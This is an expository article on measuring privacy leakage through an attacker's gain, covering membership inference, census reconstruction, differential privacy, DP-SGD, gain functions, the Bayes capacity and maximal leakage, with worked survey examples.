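# Measuring privacy leakage by an attacker's gain: guessing adversaries, membership inference and reconstruction

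## What can an attacker learn from released data or a trained model?

Privacy leakage is the amount by which a released output improves someone's knowledge of private data. Statistical agencies publish tables, phone makers collect usage reports, and companies release machine learning models, while the underlying records stay confidential. The output still depends on those records, so someone who studies it can often infer something about them. Quantitative information flow, a field on the border of computer security and information theory, measures leakage by how much the output helps an attacker guess something about the private data.

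### Secret, mechanism and output

The secret X is the private data the attacker wants to learn about. Before seeing any output, the attacker gives each possible value x a probability P(x), and these probabilities form the prior. A mechanism is the rule, usually random, that turns the secret into a released output Y. A table of probabilities P(y|x) describes the mechanism, with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible output. Each row adds up to 1. Information theorists call this table a channel.

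In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) deliberately keep the secret X abstract. It can be one person's data, an entire database, or a password that leaks unintentionally through the delays between keystrokes. The mechanism need not be random. The blog post *Introducing Pointwise Maximal Leakage* explains that the same set-up covers fixed rules, including the extreme case of publishing the secret itself.

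Once the attacker sees a particular output y, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the probabilities of the secret's values given that output:

P(x|y) = P(y|x) · P(x) / P(y), where P(y) = Σ P(y|x′) · P(x′), summed over all possible secrets x′.

The denominator is the overall probability of seeing y. The posterior contains everything that an attacker who knows the prior and the mechanism can learn from y.

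This description fits quite different releases. In a survey on a sensitive subject where respondents randomise their answers before submitting them, X is the true answer and Y is the reported one. When a census office publishes counts for a neighbourhood, X is the file of individual returns, Y is the set of tables, and the mechanism is the counting rule plus any noise or swapping of records.

Two more cases come from machine learning. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, or weights, step by step using a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error changes with each parameter. In federated learning, the data stay on many separate devices, and each participant sends only a gradient or a similar update to a server. The participant's data are X and the update is Y. In one version, which the US standards agency NIST describes, participants first add a little random noise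 to the update. The finished weights are also an output. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) gives training a deep network and returning its weights as an example of a query on a dataset. Nobody could write out the table P(y|x) for a large network, but it exists, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order.

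### A survey with random answers

Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a health agency asks everyone whether they have it. Each person tells the truth with probability 0.75 and gives the opposite answer with probability 0.25.

| True status | Prior | Probability of reporting "diseased" | Probability of reporting "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Healthy | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

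A report of "diseased" can come from a diseased person telling the truth (0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075) or from a healthy person reporting the opposite (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225). These probabilities sum to 0.3. Bayes' rule gives 0.075 / 0.3 = 0.25, so the report raises the chance of disease from 10% to 25%. A report of "healthy" has probability 0.7 and lowers the chance to 0.025 / 0.7, or about 3.6%.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 9. A report of "diseased" is three times as likely from a diseased person as from a healthy one, so it multiplies the prior odds by three, giving 1 to 3. The other report divides the prior odds by three, giving 1 to 27.

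People can follow this rule with a coin, using a method called randomised response. As Karmitsa and colleagues describe it, a respondent flips once and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, the respondent flips again and lets the second flip decide the answer. The agency can still calculate the true rate. If 30% of reports are "diseased", it subtracts the 25 percentage points expected from second flips and divides by 0.5 to get 10%.

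### Membership inference, reconstruction and attribute inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the data behind an output. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) did this with pooled DNA, even though geneticists had assumed that the frequencies of genetic variants across a group hide the individuals in it. The attacker has the target's genotype and the variant frequencies in both the mixture and a reference population of similar ancestry. For each variant, the method takes the target's distance from the reference population and subtracts the target's distance from the mixture. These differences average out near zero if the target is absent, but lean positive if the target is present, because the target's DNA has pulled the mixture slightly towards them. Each variant reveals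 almost nothing, but the test combines around 500,000 of them, and it detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

Membership can itself be sensitive. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part reveals the diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, accepts that kind of case but considers membership a weaker disclosure than other kinds. Most training sets cover only a sample of the population, so the matching record might belong to somebody else with the same age, job and postcode, and the target can plausibly deny being in the data. How well this protects the target depends on what the attacker already knows. Denial is a good defence against a neighbour who knows a few facts, but not against somebody who has the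 target's genotype at half a million positions.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker produces a record, or a close copy of it, from the output. The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 US census in 180 sets of tables, many of them for single city blocks. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of those sets to find lists of residents, with sex, age, race and ethnicity, that would reproduce the published counts. If only one list fits, the tables reveal the records. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from published data alone that every rebuilt record matched the confidential file, with ages grouped into 38 bins. The confidential file differed slightly from the raw returns because the bureau had already swapped some households between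 places to protect privacy. Trained models can be attacked in the same way, and NIST lists several attacks that rebuilt training examples from a neural network's parameters.

In attribute inference, a narrower attack, the attacker often knows most of a record and wants an unknown field. Abowd and colleagues went on to infer race and ethnicity for 3.4 million people whose answers differed from the most common on their block, and were right 95% of the time. Critics doubted that such attacks beat guessing. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* puts the success rate at 77.8% for a guesser who gives everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block. This is a fair objection to any success rate over the whole population, which means little until one subtracts what the attacker could have guessed. But this kind of guessing does not explain the 95%,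 because the most common answer is wrong by definition for those 3.4 million people. The 77.8% also relies on census data about each block, so the baseline itself depends on what one assumes the attacker knows at the start.

These attacks overlap. Domingo-Ferrer points out that an attacker can find an unknown field by running a series of membership tests. For example, the attacker can test whether the target's record with the diagnosis "cancer" was in the training data, then repeat the test with other diagnoses. Testing every possible combination of field values would reconstruct the whole dataset, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that a sufficiently accurate membership test yields a reconstruction attack for any learning algorithm. In the proof, the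 attacker designs the distribution that the training data come from, which real attackers rarely do.

In *SoK*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) describe the different inference risks in one framework by writing each as a game, a random experiment that the attacker wins or loses. Gain functions, which score an attacker's guesses, provide another shared framework. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) lists membership and attribute inference among the attacks that gain functions can express.

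### Differential privacy

The standard defence is differential privacy (DP), which limits how much the probabilities of a mechanism's outputs may change when one record changes. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one of them is the other with a single record added. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

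With δ = 0 this is pure ε-differential privacy. No output may be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it, so a smaller ε means a stricter limit. Some definitions let neighbours differ by replacing a record instead. A replacement amounts to a removal and an addition, so a mechanism that meets the first limit at ε is only sure to meet this one at 2ε. The δ allows for a small chance of failure. Karmitsa and colleagues note that a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes their full record still satisfies the definition once δ exceeds 1/n, so in practice δ has to be far smaller than that. The guarantee also holds after post-processing, which is any further computation on the output that does not use the secret again.

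Local differential privacy (LDP) applies the limit to one person's data, before the data reach any collector. It requires

P(y|x) ≤ e^ε · P(y|x′)

for every output y and every pair of possible values x and x′. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008), an early study of learning under differential privacy, treats "local" and "randomized response" as two names for the same class of algorithms. The disease survey belongs to it. The largest ratio in its table is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so it satisfies LDP with ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

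Respondents no longer have to trust the agency, but the statistics are less accurate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people have a condition. If a trusted agency counted them and added noise from the Laplace distribution, the typical error at ε = ln 3 would be between one and two people. Under randomised response with the same ε, it would be about 27 people.

DP-SGD carries differential privacy into the training of models. The letters stand for stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method of training on random batches of examples. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, change each step as follows:

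1. Draw a random group of about L examples and compute a separate gradient g for each.
2. Clip every gradient to length at most C, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divide by L.
4. Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.

Clipping caps the influence of any single example, and the noise is in proportion to the cap. The privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole procedure, reads the final parameters and controls all the other training data. Each step adds to the privacy loss, so a separate calculation adds up the total. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 1% of the data in each group, the method of Abadi and colleagues gives ε ≈ 1.26, where the best general theorem of the time gave 9.34. Both figures describe the same algorithm with the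 same noise, and the lower one comes from a better proof. A stated ε is an upper limit, so it may be far above what the mechanism actually leaks.

### Starting from the attacker

The 2020 US census shows how hard it can be to interpret ε on its own. NIST gives ε for that release as 19.61. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the formula allows one person's record to make some output up to 330 million times as likely, which sounds like hardly any protection. Yet Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 system defeated their reconstruction-based attacks. The definition of differential privacy constrains the mechanism but does not model an attacker, so working out what an attacker could learn requires further analysis.

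Researchers have worked out some of what differential privacy (DP) implies about attackers. For instance, it limits the success of membership inference. Saeidian and colleagues accept such interpretations but stress that the definition of DP does not follow from them. They think this gap has prolonged the debate over whether DP relies on an unstated assumption that the records in a database are independent, and that explicit assumptions about the attacker might have prevented that debate.

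Their own method instead starts with a description of an attacker and derives the measure from it. This attacker sees the output but cannot influence it, knows both the prior and the mechanism, and has unlimited computing power. Assuming unlimited computing power is cautious, because no real attacker with the same knowledge can guess better. It is harder to choose a cautious assumption about what the attacker knows. In the disease survey, a report of "diseased" raises a stranger's estimate from 10% to 25%, but it raises the estimate of a doctor who had already seen symptoms from 50% to 75%.

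The attacker's aim matters as much. An attacker who only has to guess the person's status will guess "healthy" after either report, since the probability of disease is at most 25%, so the survey answer doesn't help. An attacker who is rewarded only for correctly picking out a diseased person expects 2.5 times as much reward after a report of "diseased" as before it. The figure of 2.5 depends on the attacker's prior and aim, and anyone who finds it misleading can say which of these assumptions they would change.

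## How does a gain function state what an attacker wants?

A gain function assigns a number to each combination of a guess and a possible secret, giving how much the attacker gains by making that guess when that secret is the real one. The idea grew out of a simpler measure, which counts only a correct guess of the whole secret on the first try.

### One exact guess

By 2009 most researchers in quantitative information flow were measuring leakage with Shannon entropy, the minimum average number of bits needed to transmit a secret. Leakage was the drop in entropy once the attacker had seen the output. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that this measure gives poor warning of a guessing attack. In one example, the secret is a 64-bit number and all values are equally likely. One program publishes the number if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise publishes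 a 1. A second program always publishes the last nine bits. Measured by Shannon entropy, the first leaks about 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves the attacker to choose among 2^55 equally likely numbers.

Smith proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, and named this chance the vulnerability of the secret. Before the output, the best guess is the most probable value. After an output y, it is the most probable value under the posterior, and Smith averages over the outputs:

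V(X) = max P(x), over all secrets x

V(X|Y) = Σ P(y) · max P(x|y), summed over all outputs y.

Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of V(X|Y) / V(X), so one bit of leakage means the output doubles the attacker's chance. The first program leaks about 61 bits by this measure and the second leaks 9.

Smith admitted that the measure is crude, since it considers only one guess and real attackers often get several. But m guesses are at most m times as likely to succeed as one, so if a practical number of guesses is dangerous, a single guess already has an appreciable chance of success.

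That bound is less helpful for comparing mechanisms. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) compares Smith's first program with a second that always publishes all but the last three bits. One guess succeeds about one time in eight against either program, so their min-entropy leakage is practically the same. Three guesses succeed three times in eight against the second program, but still only about one time in eight against Smith's, where the attacker either knows the secret or has almost no idea. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, however, Smith's program leaks more, because the attacker can tell when the answer is certain and guess only then, while any single guess against the second program has at best a one-in-eight chance.

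### Guesses, gains and vulnerability

In 2012 Mário Alvim, Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis, Catuscia Palamidessi and Geoffrey Smith replaced the single exact guess with a set of guesses the attacker may make and a gain function g(x,w), the attacker's reward for making guess w when the secret is x. The analyst chooses both. A guess can be a possible value of the secret or any other action whose payoff depends on the secret, including doing nothing.

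Vulnerability is now the expected gain of the best guess. The prior vulnerability is

V_g(X) = max over w of Σ P(x) · g(x,w), summed over all secrets x.

For the posterior vulnerability, the attacker sees an output, picks the best guess for that output, and collects the expected gain. The definition then averages over outputs:

V_g(X|Y) = Σ P(y) · [max over w of Σ P(x|y) · g(x,w)].

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) writes the same quantity without posteriors. For each output y, it takes the largest value over guesses w of Σₓ P(x) · P(y|x) · g(x,w), then adds these values over all outputs. This form is quicker to calculate by hand.

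The g-leakage is the ratio V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X) or the difference V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X). The 2012 definition takes the logarithm of the ratio, which only changes the scale. An output can't lower the attacker's average gain, because they can ignore it and guess as they would have without it. The difference is therefore never negative, and the ratio is never below 1 when the gains are non-negative.

### Four basic gains

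The exact-guess gain is 1 if w = x and 0 otherwise. It turns the formulas above back into Smith's.

For an attacker who gets k tries at a password, a guess w is a set of up to k passwords, and the gain is 1 if the true password is in the set and 0 otherwise. The best set holds the k most probable passwords, and its total probability is the vulnerability. If the three most common passwords have probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1%, the vulnerability is 6% for a login page that allows three attempts. The attacker loses nothing by choosing all three in advance, because a rejection rules out only the password that was tried.

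Some attackers only need a guess that is close to the secret. If d(x,w) is the distance between the secret and the guess, scaled so that the largest distance is 1, a suitable gain function is g(x,w) = 1 − d(x,w). Chatzikokolakis and colleagues illustrate this with a person who is equally likely to be at any of the four corners of a square. Guessing a corner gives an average gain of about 0.40, while guessing the centre gives 0.5, even though the person is not there. If an output reveals whether the person is on the north or south side, the chance of an exact guess doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, but the average closeness gain rises only from 0.5 to about 0.65, a ratio of 1.29.

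An attacker may also want to know only one property of the secret. The gain is 1 if the secret has the guessed property and 0 otherwise. In another example from Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, the secret is one of five people, Ann, Sue, Paul, Bob and Tom, and the attacker wants the person's gender. If all five are equally likely, guessing "male" succeeds with probability 0.6. An output that reveals whether the name has three letters doubles the chance of naming the person, from 0.2 to 0.4. It doesn't help an attacker who wants the gender, because the three-letter names belong to two women and two men. The chance of guessing the gender is 0.5 for those four people and 1 for Paul, which still averages to 0.6.

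Under the exact, k-tries and property gains, a guess is a set of possible secrets, and the attacker wins if the true secret is in the set. Membership inference also fits this form, since "the dataset contains the target's record" is a property of the dataset. But reconstruction usually needs a gain based on how close the guess is to the true secret.

### The survey under different gains

In the disease survey, an attacker with the exact-guess gain guesses "healthy" before and after either report. That guess is right with probability 0.9 at first, 0.75 after a report of "diseased" (which has probability 0.3) and 0.964 after a report of "healthy". The average after the report is

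0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.964 = 0.9.

The ratio is 1, the difference is 0, and the min-entropy leakage is 0 bits, even though every report has changed the attacker's beliefs. The exact-guess gain reflects a change of belief only if it changes the best guess. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes a cancer test that detects 90% of cases and gives false alarms to 7% of healthy people. If one person in 125 has cancer, a positive result raises the probability from 0.8% to about 9.4%. The best guess is still "no cancer", so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

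An attacker, such as a company selling an expensive treatment, might instead gain 5 from correctly identifying a diseased person and 1 from correctly identifying a healthy one. "Diseased" then becomes the better guess once the probability of disease exceeds one in six, and a report of "diseased" raises the probability from below that threshold to above it. The prior vulnerability is still 0.9, from guessing "healthy". The posterior vulnerability is 5 × 0.075 = 0.375 from reports of "diseased" plus 0.675 from reports of "healthy", or 1.05. The ratio is about 1.17. Other weights can give a higher ratio, up to a maximum determined by the mechanism's table.

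A gain function can reward guessing the disease and still produce no average leakage. If "diseased" is the only guess that ever earns a gain, the attacker makes it after every report. A report of "diseased" then raises the expected gain to 2.5 times its prior value, a report of "healthy" lowers it to 0.36 times that value, and the average ratio is 1.

A single output can also make the attacker look worse off. A report of "diseased" cuts the success rate of the exact guess from 0.9 to 0.75, so subtracting the prior vulnerability gives a leakage of −0.15 for that output, even though the attacker has learned something. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, attribute this to using the attacker's beliefs both to choose a guess and to judge how well it does. They separate the two uses, which lets us score the old and new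 guesses against the same updated probabilities. In the survey, both guesses are "healthy" and score 0.75, so the leakage is zero, which is more sensible than −0.15.

### Ratio or difference?

A leak can look serious when measured by the ratio and negligible when measured by the difference. In an example that Alvim and colleagues take from the 2012 work, a file holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a program publishes the password of one user picked at random. This raises the chance of guessing the whole file from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990. For an attacker who wants any one user's password, the chance of success rises from 2^−10, about one in a thousand, to certainty. The ratio is 1,024 for both attackers, while the difference is practically zero for the first and 0.999 for the second. For an attacker who wants one particular user's password, the ratio is only about 2.

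The difference can also mislead. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 has the same difference as a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, but the first turns a hopeless attack into a promising one. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only when both measures are large. They also note that if gains are in money, the difference is what the attacker can expect to earn from the output, so it can be compared with the cost of the attack. For a given prior and gain function, both measures agree on which of two mechanisms leaks more, because both compare against the same prior vulnerability.

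The two measures also react differently to changes in the gains. Multiplying every gain by a positive constant, for instance by converting dollars to cents, leaves the ratio alone and multiplies the difference. Adding a constant to every gain raises both vulnerabilities by that constant, so the difference stays the same and the ratio moves. Here is the attacker with the 5-to-1 gain again:

| Added to every gain | Prior vulnerability | Posterior vulnerability | Ratio | Difference |
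|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 11.05 | 1.01 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| −0.9 | 0 | 0.15 | undefined | 0.15 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.15 |

The attacker makes the same guesses in every row. With −0.8, for example, the gain is −0.8 for a wrong guess, and 4.2 or 0.2 for a correct guess instead of 5 or 1.

Penalizing only wrong guesses has a slightly different effect, because correct guesses keep their full reward. In the example of the person at one of four corners, the north-or-south output raises the chance of an exact guess from 0.25 to 0.5. With a penalty of 0.2 for each wrong guess, the vulnerabilities become 0.1 and 0.4, so their ratio rises from 2 to 4 and their difference from 0.25 to 0.3. This penalty is equivalent to multiplying every gain by 1.2 and then subtracting 0.2, and only the multiplication affects the difference.

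### Why gains are non-negative

The most obvious problem with negative gains is that the ratio stops making sense once the prior vulnerability reaches zero, as the last two rows of the table show. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, add that zero should mean "not vulnerable at all", so no vulnerability should be lower. They still allow penalties for individual guesses, provided the best guess always has a finite, non-negative expected gain.

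That weaker rule is enough for studying one gain function at a time, but under it the ratio of posterior to prior vulnerability has no maximum over all gain functions. Suppose an attacker can accuse a survey respondent of having the disease, which gains 1 if true and loses 0.2 if false, or can stay silent and gain 0.001. Before the report, an accusation has an expected gain of 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, so silence is better and the prior vulnerability is 0.001. After a report of "diseased", an accusation has an expected gain of 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1. The posterior vulnerability is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0307, about 31 times the prior vulnerability. Cutting the gain from silence to 0.00001 makes the ratio about 3,000, and the ratio grows without limit as that gain approaches zero. If no gain may be negative, the ratio for this survey cannot exceed 1.5.

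A gain function can still describe an attacker who fears mistakes. In the alarm example, suppose a correct guess is worth 1, silence 0 and a wrong guess −1. Adding 1 to each value removes the negative one and gives gains of 2, 1 and 0. The prior vulnerability is then practically 1. Smith's program raises it to 1.125, and the program that hides three bits leaves it at 1, so Smith's program is still the more dangerous. But the ratio of posterior to prior vulnerability now depends on the constant added, so anyone who reports it has to decide what counts as gaining nothing. Reporting the difference instead requires choosing a unit of gain.

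### Which measures of vulnerability fit?

One can also start from the properties that any sensible measure of vulnerability should have, rather than from an attacker, and ask which measures have them. Alvim and colleagues did this in the 2019 paper for rules that assign a non-negative number to each probability distribution over the secret. They focus on continuity and convexity. Continuity means that a tiny change in the probabilities should not make the vulnerability jump. They explain convexity with a game in which somebody picks one of two distributions at random and draws a password from it. An attacker who learns which distribution was picked should do at least as well, on average, as one who knows only the mixture of the two.

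They prove that gain functions produce exactly the measures that satisfy both conditions, though some of these measures need an infinite list of guesses. To see why in the survey example, let p be the probability of disease. The expected gain of each guess is a straight line in p. With the exact-guess gain, the lines are p for "diseased" and 1 − p for "healthy". The vulnerability is the height of the highest line at each p, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. Conversely, any convex curve is the upper edge of its tangent lines, and each tangent can serve as a guess whose gains are the heights of the line at p = 0 and p = 1.

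The same graph shows why the leakage is zero. With the exact-guess gain, the two lines cross at p = 0.5. The prior of 0.1 and the posteriors of 0.036 and 0.25 all lie to the left of the crossing, on the same straight line, so the expected gain over the posteriors equals the gain at the prior. The 5-to-1 gain moves the crossing to p = 1/6, between the two posteriors.

The 2019 paper shows that, when vulnerability is averaged over outputs, convexity is equivalent to requiring that leakage is never negative, and also to requiring that post-processing never increases vulnerability. Any continuous measure that uses this averaging and meets either requirement can therefore be written with a gain function, even if its designer had no attacker in mind.

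Shannon entropy passes the test, despite Smith's criticism. The attacker guesses a whole probability distribution, and the gain is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true secret. The attacker does best by reporting their honest beliefs, and the difference between posterior and prior vulnerability is Shannon's measure of leakage. For the survey it is about 0.07 bits, so this gain captures the changes of belief that the exact guess misses. A measure equal to 1 when some value has probability of at least two thirds, and 0 otherwise, fails because it jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold. Min-entropy fails if one averages the entropies themselves. Alvim and colleagues give a case where the average rises from 0.58 to 0.67 bits after the output, which would mean that the attacker lost information by seeing it. Smith's definition avoids this by averaging the chances of success before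 taking the logarithm.

The theorem covers the vulnerability of a single distribution, but not how to combine results across outputs. Averaging gives almost no weight to a rare output, even one that reveals the secret completely, so a cautious analyst might take the maximum instead. Information theorists have proposed another family of measures, α-leakage, for which nobody had found a gain function. In *A Generalization of Axiomatic Approach to Information Leakage*, Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024) extend the framework to include this family by transforming the gains, averaging the results, and reversing the transformation. The extended framework also includes local differential privacy as a special case.

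## How much can a release help any attacker on average?

An analyst who publishes data seldom knows the attacker's prior, and is even less able to foresee the attacker's aim, because harmless facts can become sensitive later. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a person's favourite dish, which might reveal a health risk once researchers find a link between diet and disease. A single limit on g-leakage that holds for every prior and every gain function would therefore be useful.

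The Bayes capacity of a mechanism is the largest ratio of posterior to prior vulnerability that any prior and any non-negative gain function can produce. There are infinitely many of both, so the definition looks impossible to compute. But the answer is a short sum over the columns of the mechanism's table:

C = Σ max P(y|x), taking the largest entry in each output's column and adding these over all outputs y.

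In the disease survey, the largest entry in each column is 0.75, so C = 1.5. No attacker can gain, on average, more than 1.5 times as much with the report as without it.

The capacity is 1 for a mechanism that leaks nothing and equals the number of possible secrets for one that leaks everything (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*). It also can't exceed the number of outputs, because no entry in the table is above 1. If the mechanism uses no randomness, the capacity is exactly the number of different outputs it can produce, so Smith's program that publishes the last nine bits of a number has a capacity of 512.

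### The Miracle Theorem

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) proved that the sum is an upper bound on every g-leakage. Researchers now call this result the Miracle Theorem. Its four-line proof uses M(y), the largest entry in the column of output y.

1. By the formula for posterior vulnerability, V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x P(x) · P(y|x) · g(x,w).
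2. Replace each P(y|x) with M(y), which is at least as large. Since no gain is negative, no term gets smaller, so V_g(X|Y) ≤ Σ_y max_w Σ_x P(x) · M(y) · g(x,w).
3. M(y) is the same for every secret and every guess, so it can move to the front: Σ_y M(y) · [max_w Σ_x P(x) · g(x,w)].
4. The bracket is the prior vulnerability, which is the same for every output. Adding up the M(y) gives V_g(X|Y) ≤ C · V_g(X).

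Only the second line of the proof needs the gains to be non-negative. The attacker from the previous section gains 1 for a true accusation and loses 0.2 for a false one. After a report of "diseased", an accusation contributes 0.1 × 0.75 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.03 to the sum. The second line would replace the 0.25 with 0.75, which triples the penalty and makes the contribution −0.06. The supposed upper limit is then below the true value, which is why that attacker could reach ratios of 31 and 3,000.

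### The gain that reaches the limit

An attacker can reach this limit exactly. If half the population had the disease, the ordinary exact guess would be enough to reach it, since the report would raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75. Saeidian and colleagues point out that a uniform prior like this one is always the worst case for the exact-guess gain.

When only 10% have the disease, the exact-guess ratio is 1, and reaching 1.5 requires another gain function. In 2014 Alvim and colleagues found one that works for any prior in which every secret is possible. It assigns a gain of 1/P(x) to correctly guessing the secret x, and 0 to a wrong guess. In the survey, the gain is therefore 10 for correctly guessing "diseased" and about 1.11 for correctly guessing "healthy".

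| | Expected gain from guessing "diseased" | Expected gain from guessing "healthy" | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 1 |
| Contribution from reports of "diseased" | 0.075 × 10 = 0.75 | 0.225 × 1.11 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Contribution from reports of "healthy" | 0.025 × 10 = 0.25 | 0.675 × 1.11 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

The posterior vulnerability is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, against a prior vulnerability of 1. For any mechanism, the gain of 1/P(x) cancels the prior probability P(x) and leaves only P(y|x), so the attacker's best guess for each output is the secret with the largest entry in that output's column.

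These payments are what a bookmaker would offer at fair odds. Without further information, a bet on any secret returns its stake on average. A winning bet on a rare secret pays more to make up for the low chance of winning, so a correct guess that someone has a condition affecting one person in a million pays a million times the stake. Someone who sees the survey report before betting gets back 1.5 times the stake on average.

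The cancer test from the previous section has a min-entropy leakage of zero, but its capacity is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83. When one person in 125 has cancer, an attacker reaches this capacity if identifying a cancer patient gains them 124 times as much as identifying a healthy person. Such an attacker is plausible, since an insurer might care much more about the few people who are ill.

### Guessing a function of the secret

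Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, arrived at the same sum without choosing a gain function. They objected that nobody had given a practical meaning to the gain function that reaches the maximum. Their attacker tries to guess some value U and is either right or wrong. U depends on the secret X, possibly with some extra randomness, and the output Y is related to U only through X.

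One of their examples is Secure Shell (SSH), a system for logging in to a remote computer. It sends each keystroke at once in a separate packet, so an eavesdropper can time the user's typing. X is the timing of the packets, Y is the timing after some defence has altered it, and U is the password. The designer of the defence doesn't know how passwords and timings are related, and so considers every possible U. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest ratio that results:

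maximal leakage = log of the maximum, over all U, of Pr(correct guess of U after seeing Y) / Pr(correct guess of U without seeing Y).

Issa and colleagues prove that this maximum is again C, if each column's largest entry is taken only over secrets with a positive prior probability. For the survey, C is 1.5, so maximal leakage is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. The designer controls this factor of 1.5 but not the attacker's starting chance. If the attacker had one chance in 1,000 of guessing some fact about a respondent, the report raises it to at most 1.5 in 1,000.

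The prior matters only in which secrets it gives nonzero probability, so nobody has to estimate how common each password is.

### Splitting likely values into pieces

U can be random because considering only fixed functions of the respondent's status would miss all the leakage in the survey. "Healthy" has a probability above one half after either report, so the best guess for any fixed function is its value for "healthy", both before and after the report.

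Issa and colleagues reach the maximum by splitting each likely secret into pieces as probable as the rarest secret. For example, a clinic with ten rooms might send everyone with the disease to room 1 and spread the healthy people at random over the other nine, so that each room receives 10% of the population. The attacker wants to guess a person's room.

Without the report, every room is an equally good guess, with a chance of 0.1. After a report of "diseased", the attacker guesses room 1 and is right with probability 0.25. After a report of "healthy", any of the other rooms will do, and the chance is 0.964 / 9, or about 0.107. The average is

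0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.107 = 0.15,

which is 1.5 times the starting chance. If the probabilities don't divide evenly, each secret can leave one smaller piece over, but the attacker never needs to guess it. The same way of splitting works for every mechanism, since it depends only on the prior.

Splitting also gives the fair-odds gain a practical meaning. A guess of room 1 is always right for a diseased person, while a guess of any one of the other rooms is right one time in nine for a healthy person. Identifying the disease is therefore worth nine times as much as identifying health, as under the gain of 1/P(x). Saeidian and colleagues prove that every non-negative gain function has the same leakage as some random function of the secret, and that every random function of the secret has the same leakage as some non-negative gain function.

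The maximum ratio stays the same when Issa and colleagues allow the attacker any fixed number of guesses, or let the attacker choose which fact to guess after seeing the output. More guesses raise the chance of success both with and without the output, so they don't raise the maximum. Accepting guesses within some distance of the truth can't raise it either.

### What the measure treats as dangerous

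Maximal leakage is always at least as large as Shannon's measure and can be much larger. For the survey, maximal leakage is 0.58 bits, while the Shannon capacity, which is the maximum of Shannon's measure over all priors, is about 0.19 bits. Issa and colleagues explain that Shannon capacity concerns messages that a receiver can recover reliably, whereas an attacker may benefit from a guess that is still probably wrong.

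Issa and colleagues show that if the secret can be any real number and the mechanism adds Gaussian noise, the maximal leakage is infinite, however large the noise's standard deviation. Noise of a fixed size doesn't hide the secret's rough location, which the attacker may have had an arbitrarily small chance of guessing beforehand. If the secret must lie in an interval of width r and the noise has standard deviation σ, the capacity is finite, at 1 + r / (σ√(2π)), or about 1.4 when r equals σ. Clipping the gradients in DP-SGD limits their range in a similar way, and Biswas and colleagues use Bayes capacity to compare different kinds of noise in training.

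Rounding the keystroke timings can leak less than adding noise to them. Issa and colleagues compare two defences that both delay packets by 1/λ seconds on average, where λ is the average number of packets per second. Delaying each packet by a random amount leaks 2λ nats (natural-logarithm units) per second. Collecting the packets and sending them only at fixed times leaks 1.5λ nats per second, with a negligible chance of having to drop any packets.

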